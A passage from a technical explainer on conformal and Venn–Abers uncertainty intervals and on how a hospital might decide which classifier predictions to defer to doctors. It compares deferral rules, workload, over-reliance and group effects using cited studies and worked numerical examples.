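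Bob's shortest intervals are always wrong, while his longest are wrong only 20% of the time. Treating a short interval as a sign of a safe prediction would therefore mean trusting his least reliable predictions.

The general trick is to return, with probability p, an interval with coverage (1 − α) / p, and otherwise an empty interval or a single point. The overall coverage is still at least 1 − α. The average length falls if raising the coverage lengthens the intervals less than proportionally, as in Bob's case, where the coverage rises by a third and the length by a quarter. Min and colleagues applied the trick to standard conformal regression on ten data sets and got shorter average intervals on nine, by up to 5%. They had added a bias to the labels to imitate a badly specified model, so the result shows that the trick can work but doesn't show how often it would in practice. If the conformal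 scores follow a normal distribution, the trick makes the average interval longer.

Min and colleagues argue that methods that scale each interval by an estimate of difficulty can unintentionally behave like Bob's. If the estimate is mostly random and researchers retrain it until the average length looks good, the shorter intervals are due to luck. As a check, they propose interval stability, the variance of an interval's length when the same method runs repeatedly on the same case with the same calibration data. This variance is 0 for Alice's method and 0.75 × 0.25 × 5², or about 4.7, for Bob's.

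Wide intervals can be misleading too. Ries and colleagues simulated data with known true probabilities and checked how often 90% credible intervals contained them. Intervals from Markov chain Monte Carlo had an average width of 0.22 and contained the true probability 91% of the time. Those from variational inference were wider, averaging 0.38, but contained it only 59% of the time, presumably because many were in the wrong place.

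Average width is an equally poor way to compare Venn–Abers predictors. The Venn predictor with a single category has extremely narrow intervals and passes the stability check, even though it gives every patient the same interval.

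## Passing wide-interval cases to people

A hospital that defers some of its patients from a classifier to a doctor needs a rule for choosing them. It could choose those with the widest probability intervals, but how well this works depends on the doctor's errors as well as the classifier's.

### Three deferral rules

The oldest rule, which C. K. Chow worked out in papers of 1957 and 1970, uses only the probability. If an error has a loss of 1 and a deferral has a loss of λ, the hospital should defer a patient to a doctor when the more probable label has a probability below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, the doctor sees every patient whose probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, describe Chow's rule as optimal, which is true if the probabilities are right and every deferral has the same loss.

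The rule also works when the two kinds of error are not equally harmful. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed positive has a loss of 4. For a patient with probability p, the expected loss is 4p for label 0 and 1 − p for label 1. These are equal at p = 0.2, which is the decision threshold. If a deferral has a loss of 0.5, counting the doctor's time and her mistakes, the hospital should defer when both 4p and 1 − p are above 0.5, which happens when p is between 0.125 and 0.5. This range extends much further above the threshold than below it because false alarms, though less harmful, are common there.

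A second rule defers patients whose interval is wider than some cut-off, such as 0.1. A third defers patients whose interval contains the threshold, since the two assumed labels then lead to different decisions. The rules often disagree:

| Interval | Merged probability | Chow's rule | Width above 0.1 | Contains 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.21 | Defer | Keep | Defer |
| 0.45 to 0.80 | 0.59 | Keep | Defer | Keep |
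| 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.31 | Defer | Keep | Keep |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.24 | Defer | Defer | Defer |

The interval from 0.18 to 0.22 is narrow, but it contains the threshold of 0.2, so its lower end gives label 0 and its upper end gives label 1. Either label has an expected loss of about 0.8, so deferring is better, with a loss of 0.5. The interval from 0.45 to 0.80 is nearly nine times as wide, but both ends are far above the threshold and give label 1. If the merged probability is right, that label has about a 41% chance of being a false alarm. A false alarm has a loss of 1, so the expected loss is about 0.41, which is lower than the loss from deferring.

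Venn–Abers intervals are too narrow for the third rule to test whether the data settle the decision. With 10,000 calibration patients, a typical interval just above the threshold might run from 0.205 to 0.209, but the share of positives in its block has a standard error of about 0.025, so the true rate could easily be below 0.2. A confidence interval for the block's rate would suit this rule better. In the example, the rule also adds little to Chow's. Any interval that contains 0.2 merges under log loss to a probability between 0.17 and 0.56, and Chow's rule already defers everyone from 0.125 to 0.5.

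Chow's rule is hard to beat in practice, even with imperfect probabilities. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 ways of letting a neural network abstain, on 44 data sets. Rejecting the cases with the lowest top probability was among the best methods. Averaging that probability over several networks always ranked first, though many other methods were not significantly worse.

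Pugnana and colleagues divide each error rate by the error rate from always guessing the more common class. On two-class data, reducing the share of cases kept from 99% to 70% lowered this ratio from 0.49 to 0.36 for the simple rule, but only from 0.54 to 0.53 for one method that trains a separate model to predict the network's errors. None of the 18 methods uses interval width, but the results show how strong a baseline a width-based method would have to beat.

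### The gain depends on the person

Suppose a classifier makes 800 errors on 10,000 patients. The hospital defers 1,000 of these patients to doctors. The classifier errs on 20% of the deferred group, so 200 of the 800 errors are in that group and 600 remain. If doctors err on 12% of the deferred patients, they add 120 errors and the total falls to 720. If they err on 25%, they add 250 and the total rises to 850. The total stays at 800 if doctors err on 20%, the same rate as the classifier.

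A good deferral rule therefore looks for patients on whom doctors do better than the classifier, who need not be the ones on whom the classifier does worst. Here is an invented comparison of two rules that each defer 1,000 patients:

| Rule | Classifier's errors among the deferred | Errors among the kept | Doctors' errors among the deferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide interval | 200 | 600 | 120 | 720 |
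| Probability near the threshold | 400 | 400 | 380 | 780 |

The hospital makes fewer errors overall with the first rule, because the doctors are almost as likely as the classifier to get those borderline patients wrong. The second rule would still look better on a risk–coverage curve, because its error rate among the kept patients is 4.4% instead of 6.7%.

This is the best case for using width, and it rests on the difference between class overlap and lack of data. Half of the patients with an antibody level of 40 are sick, so a doctor who sees only the same blood measurements can do no better than a coin toss. For the patient at 95, the hospital has two records, but the doctor may know from a textbook or a colleague what such a level means. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* similarly argues that its longer dose intervals should prompt a neurologist to check things like the patient's protein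 intake or sleep before changing the medication. The researchers did not test this with neurologists, and they leave a formal deferral rule to future work.

The argument can fail for both patients. The doctor may be able to examine the patient at 40 or order a second blood test, and then the overlap exists only in the classifier's inputs. If the hospital has seen only two patients at 95, its doctors have not seen many either. The patient at 95 gets a wide Venn–Abers interval only if her score is rare too.

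The Venn–Abers studies in the earlier sections don't help here, since none of them measured how well people do on wide-interval cases.

### Workload

Every deferral takes up someone's time, and a fixed width cut-off makes the total hard to predict. If the hospital doubles its calibration set, for instance, its intervals will shrink by roughly a third and fewer will exceed the cut-off, even though the patients are no easier to diagnose.

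The hospital can avoid this by fixing the share of patients it defers instead of the width. To defer 10%, it records the widths in a held-out sample and sets the cut-off at the 90th percentile. Pugnana and colleagues used a similar procedure with confidence scores and usually got close to the planned share, though they missed by more than 10 percentage points in a few cases. They point out that a bank could choose the share to match the number of staff it has, or fix a maximum error rate and work out how many staff it needs. With Venn–Abers, groups of patients can have the same width, so the hospital may have to break ties at random or by closeness to the threshold.

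Better confidence scores can also reduce the workload. For *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen (2023) worked with Basware, a Finnish company whose software reads invoices. Six neural networks each produce a heatmap of where a field, such as the total or the invoice number, is on the page. If the system's confidence in five important fields is too low, an employee checks the invoice.

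The existing confidence scores relied mainly on how many of the six networks agreed. Kivimäki and colleagues trained additional models on the heatmaps and on statistics about them to predict whether the system had read all five fields correctly, then calibrated the predictions. On a test set of about 24,000 invoices, the probability that a correctly read invoice got a higher score than a misread one rose from 0.795 to 0.911. At the precision the company required, the share of invoices it could process automatically rose from 65.6% to 73.2%. This leaves employees 22% fewer invoices to check, with no rise in the error rate among the automated ones.

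These results come from held-out data, not a live trial, and cover only single-page invoices with a known layout. The system also uses a single confidence score, not an interval. A calibration curve that always rises leaves invoices in the same order, so it can't change which ones are the least certain. The improvement must therefore have come from the new information in the heatmaps, including how the six networks differed. An inductive Venn–Abers interval adds no information about the case beyond the score, so it seems unlikely to produce a similar gain.

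### Over-reliance on the model

The calculation above assumes that doctors judge the deferred patients independently. Doctors who see the classifier's label may adopt it. If doctors who would err on 12% of the deferred patients copy the label for a random half of those patients, their error rate rises to 16%, total errors rise from 720 to 760, and deferral loses half its benefit.

One remedy is to hide the model's prediction from the reviewer. Bondi and colleagues (2022) tested this with conservation data in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. People judged the deferred cases more accurately when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction.

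Uncertainty displays are another possible remedy, because they might show people when to rely on the model. Jessica Hullman (2024) describes an experiment from her lab, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Participants labelled images under one of four conditions:

- no help from a model
- the model's top prediction with its probability
- its top ten predictions with their probabilities
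- a conformal set built to contain the right label 95% of the time.

On images like those in the training data, the sets offered little advantage over the other two displays and made people less accurate on some types of image. On altered images, people were slightly more accurate with the sets, even though the sets averaged about 17 labels for the easier altered images and 61 for the harder ones. The sets probably helped because they contained the correct label more often. On the altered images in the experiment, they included it 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the top ten and 70% for the top prediction. This would make the sets useful as lists of candidates, but it is little evidence that people used the sets' size as a warning.

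Participants in Hullman's experiment labelled every image, so the experiment didn't test deferral. She also notes that the stakes were low and that she would have preferred a medical task, but physicians are hard to recruit. Neither experiment showed people probability intervals. A doctor who sees "0.45 to 0.80" might take it as a reason to examine the patient more closely, or might just use the midpoint.

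Narrow intervals may also lead doctors to stop checking the patients the hospital keeps. In *CASCADE Conformal Prediction*, the patients with the narrowest Venn–Abers intervals got the shortest dose intervals. These dose intervals were the least reliable, though a neurologist might have relied on them most.

### Uneven deferral across groups

Deferral rules can affect some groups much more than others. Pugnana and colleagues studied seven two-class data sets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. When the networks kept 70% of cases, the rarer class's share of the kept cases was less than half its share of all cases for 11 of the 18 methods.

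Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 patients are sick and this value is 0.5. Of the 7,000 patients the hospital leaves to the classifier, 10%, or 700, are sick. The other 1,300 sick patients go to the doctor, so the hospital defers 65% of the sick and only 21% of the healthy. In screening this may be welcome, because most of the sick see a doctor. For loan applicants, it could mean that one group routinely waits longer for an answer. Two methods designed for imbalanced classes kept the value close to 1, so uneven deferral can be avoided.

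These results concern classes, not groups such as women or older people. For such groups, the developers of Calibrated Explanations recommend comparing rejection rates before deployment and calibrating each group separately if the rates differ. This is sensible for conformal sets, but it can backfire with a width cut-off because separate calibration gives small groups, such as the 20 children in the earlier example, much wider intervals. A single cut-off might then defer nearly all the children and hardly any adults.

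Deferring the children may be right, since the hospital knows little about how well its scores work for them. If it is not, the hospital can set a separate cut-off for each group so that the same share of each goes to the doctor. But if doctors err more often on children than the classifier does, deferral harms the children even when both groups are deferred at the same rate. The hospital therefore needs to compare the groups' error rates after the doctors have decided, as well as the number of deferrals.

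### Unfamiliar patients who are never deferred

The patient with an antibody level of 900 got an interval from 0.978 to 0.980. None of the three rules would pass her case to a doctor, although it may be the one where a doctor is most useful.

Other methods have this problem too. Pugnana and colleagues gave image classifiers pictures made of random pixels, which an ideal rule would always reject. None of the 16 methods they tested rejected every random picture on all 20 image data sets. On a data set of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all of them. The best method, which measures uncertainty by the entropy of the outputs of several networks, accepted 22% on average. But it was sometimes significantly worse at catching ordinary classification errors than a method that averages the networks' top probabilities.

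The practical solution is to run a familiarity check first and refer anyone who fails it to a person, whatever the width of the interval. This adds to the workload and still misses problems such as the one caused by the new blood analyser.

### What conformal classifiers guarantee about the kept cases

None of the rules so far guarantees an error rate among kept patients. Conformal classifiers do come with a guarantee. The classifier outputs a set of labels for each patient, and the hospital acts on the sets with exactly one label and defers the rest. Using 95% sets does not guarantee that 5% of the kept labels are wrong, though people often read it that way.

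The actual share is usually higher. A set with both labels is never wrong, and an empty set always is. If ε is the overall error rate of the sets, then

ε = P(empty) + P(wrong | one label) × P(one label),

and therefore

P(wrong | one label) = (ε − P(empty)) / P(one label).

If ε is 5%, with 1% of the sets empty and 40% containing one label, the error rate among kept patients is 0.04 / 0.40, or 10%. It can be much higher on difficult data. *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 1.73 labels per set for 95% sets on German credit data with a random forest. If no sets were empty, only 27% had a single label, and about 19% of those labels were wrong.

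Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove that the formula is exact under two conditions. The method has to break ties at random, and it has to learn each patient's true label before it assesses the next patient. A hospital that calibrates once and then uses the same calibration set for everyone gets a weaker guarantee. It has to run the method at the stricter level

ε̃ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h),

where h is the number of calibration patients. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the error rate among kept patients is at most (ε − P(empty)) / P(one label). For ε = 0.10, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration patients, the stricter level is 0.061. If half the sets at that level have one label and none are empty, the guarantee is an error rate of at most 20%. (The paper prints ε̃ in the numerator instead of ε, which would give 12%, but its preceding step seems to support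 only the larger number.)

The hospital can estimate the error rate without knowing the new patients' labels. For n patients with e empty sets and s one-label sets, the estimate is (nε − e) / s. The hospital can calculate this for many values of ε and plot the estimated error rate against the share of patients it would defer. Some shares may not be achievable. In one experiment by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, which used a nearest-neighbour method on chemical data, at most about 40% of the sets had a single label, so the classifier would have had to defer at least about 60% of the cases.

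Johansson and colleagues use a similar formula for a batch of n patients. They rank the patients by confidence, which is 1 minus the second-largest p-value. If m patients have a confidence of at least c, the expected error rate among them is n(1 − c) / m. For example, if 400 of 1,000 patients have a confidence of at least 0.95, the expected error rate among those 400 is 50/400, or 12.5%. The rate is an average over the batch, so it doesn't give the chance of error for a particular patient. The method also can't handle patients one at a time as they arrive. *Classification with Reject Option*, which shares three authors with this study, lists the method among earlier work that did not use the correct error rates.

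The estimates were nonetheless close to the actual accuracy on ten data sets. With random forests, they were off by 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.0 for Platt scaling and 4.6 for uncalibrated probabilities. Estimates of precision, the share of positive labels that are right, were off by 1.4 points, compared with 3.6 for Platt scaling. The comparison did not include Venn–Abers.

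However, the conformal method was no better at selecting which cases to keep. When the random forests rejected half of the cases, accuracy on the rest was 91.2% with the conformal method, 91.6% with Platt scaling and 91.8% with uncalibrated probabilities. The similar results are unsurprising, because with two classes the conformal ranking is practically the same as ranking by closeness to 0.5. The conformal method gives a hospital a better estimate of its remaining errors but does not reduce their number.

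Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret a set with both labels as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty, meaning that the patient comes from a region with little or no training data. Their interpretation of empty sets is doubtful when the sets are based on the classifier's probabilities. If a label needs a probability of at least 0.6 to enter the set, a patient at 0.55 gets an empty set because she is close to 0.5, even if the training data contain many patients like her. The patient with an antibody level of 900 and a score of 0.97 gets a single label, so the hospital keeps her.

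### A reject score that includes width

Calibrated Explanations lets users add Venn–Abers width to a conformal reject rule. According to Calibrated Explanations' *Reject Policy Guide*, its "ensured" option scores each possible label by

(1 − a) × interval width + a × default score,

where a is a weight between 0 and 1. With two classes, the default score is 1 minus the label's probability. A higher score means that the label fits worse, and the prediction set leaves out labels whose scores are too high compared with those in the calibration set. The software can put the cases it rejects in a queue for human review.

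The guide recommends a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, and the software does not allow a weight of 0, which would mean using width alone. The likely reason is that an interval has the same width for both labels. With width alone, both labels would get the same score, so the set would contain either both or neither, and the software would never accept a case.

Adding width can even have the opposite of the intended effect. Take two patients with a merged probability of 0.6, a weight of 0.5 and a set that admits scores up to 0.40. (They would need different calibration sets to have such different widths.)

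| Interval | Width | Score of label 1 | Score of label 0 | Set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | {0, 1} | Defer |
| 0.48 to 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | {1} | Keep |

The wide interval raises both scores, which removes the less probable label from the set and leaves only one. The software therefore accepts the patient with the wide interval and rejects the one with the narrow interval. The wide-interval patient would go to review only if the width were above 0.40, because both labels would then drop out. How often this happens depends on the data, and the rejection tests described earlier did not isolate the effect of width.

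### Learning when to defer

Learned deferral addresses the person's errors directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model on cases for which they have both the true label and a person's answer. With two classes, the model has three outputs, which are positive and sum to 1: one for each label and one for "defer". For a case with the true label y, the loss is

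−ln(output for y) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × ln(output for "defer").

The second term rewards a high "defer" output only on cases the person got right. Let p be the probability that the label is 1 and q the probability that the person is right about this case. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the three outputs become proportional to p, 1 − p and q. The model then defers whenever q is larger than both p and 1 − p, meaning that the person is more likely to be right than the model.

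A patient for whom the model's confidence is 0.9 still goes to the doctor if she is right about such patients 95% of the time, while a patient at 0.6 stays with the model if she is right only 55% of the time. If the doctor's accuracy q is the same for every patient, the rule reduces to Chow's with λ = 1 − q, so learned deferral is useful only when her accuracy varies between patients.

In the ideal case, the "defer" output equals q / (1 + q), where q is the probability that the person is correct, so the output is not itself a good estimate of q. Dividing the output by 1 minus the output recovers q, but with an imperfect model the result can be above 1. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point this out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* and train a separate yes-or-no output for each label and for the person's correctness, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1.

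The main drawback of learned deferral is that the hospital has to collect doctors' answers on many patients whose true condition it later learns, and the estimates may no longer hold when the staff changes. Interval width needs no such data. Learned deferral is also least reliable for rare kinds of patients, because the hospital has few doctors' answers about them. The argument for width is often strongest for these patients, so the hospital could combine the two approaches, for example by using width as an input to the deferral model.

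A small trial could show whether that is worthwhile. The hospital would choose 1,000 patients with wide intervals and 1,000 with narrow ones, all with similar merged probabilities, and have doctors diagnose them without seeing the classifier's label. For each group, it would then subtract the doctors' error rate from the classifier's. With error rates like those in the example, 12% for doctors and 20% for the classifier, the difference between the two results would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If the doctors' error rate were 8 points lower than the classifier's on the wide-interval patients and the same on the others, a trial of this size would very probably detect the difference.
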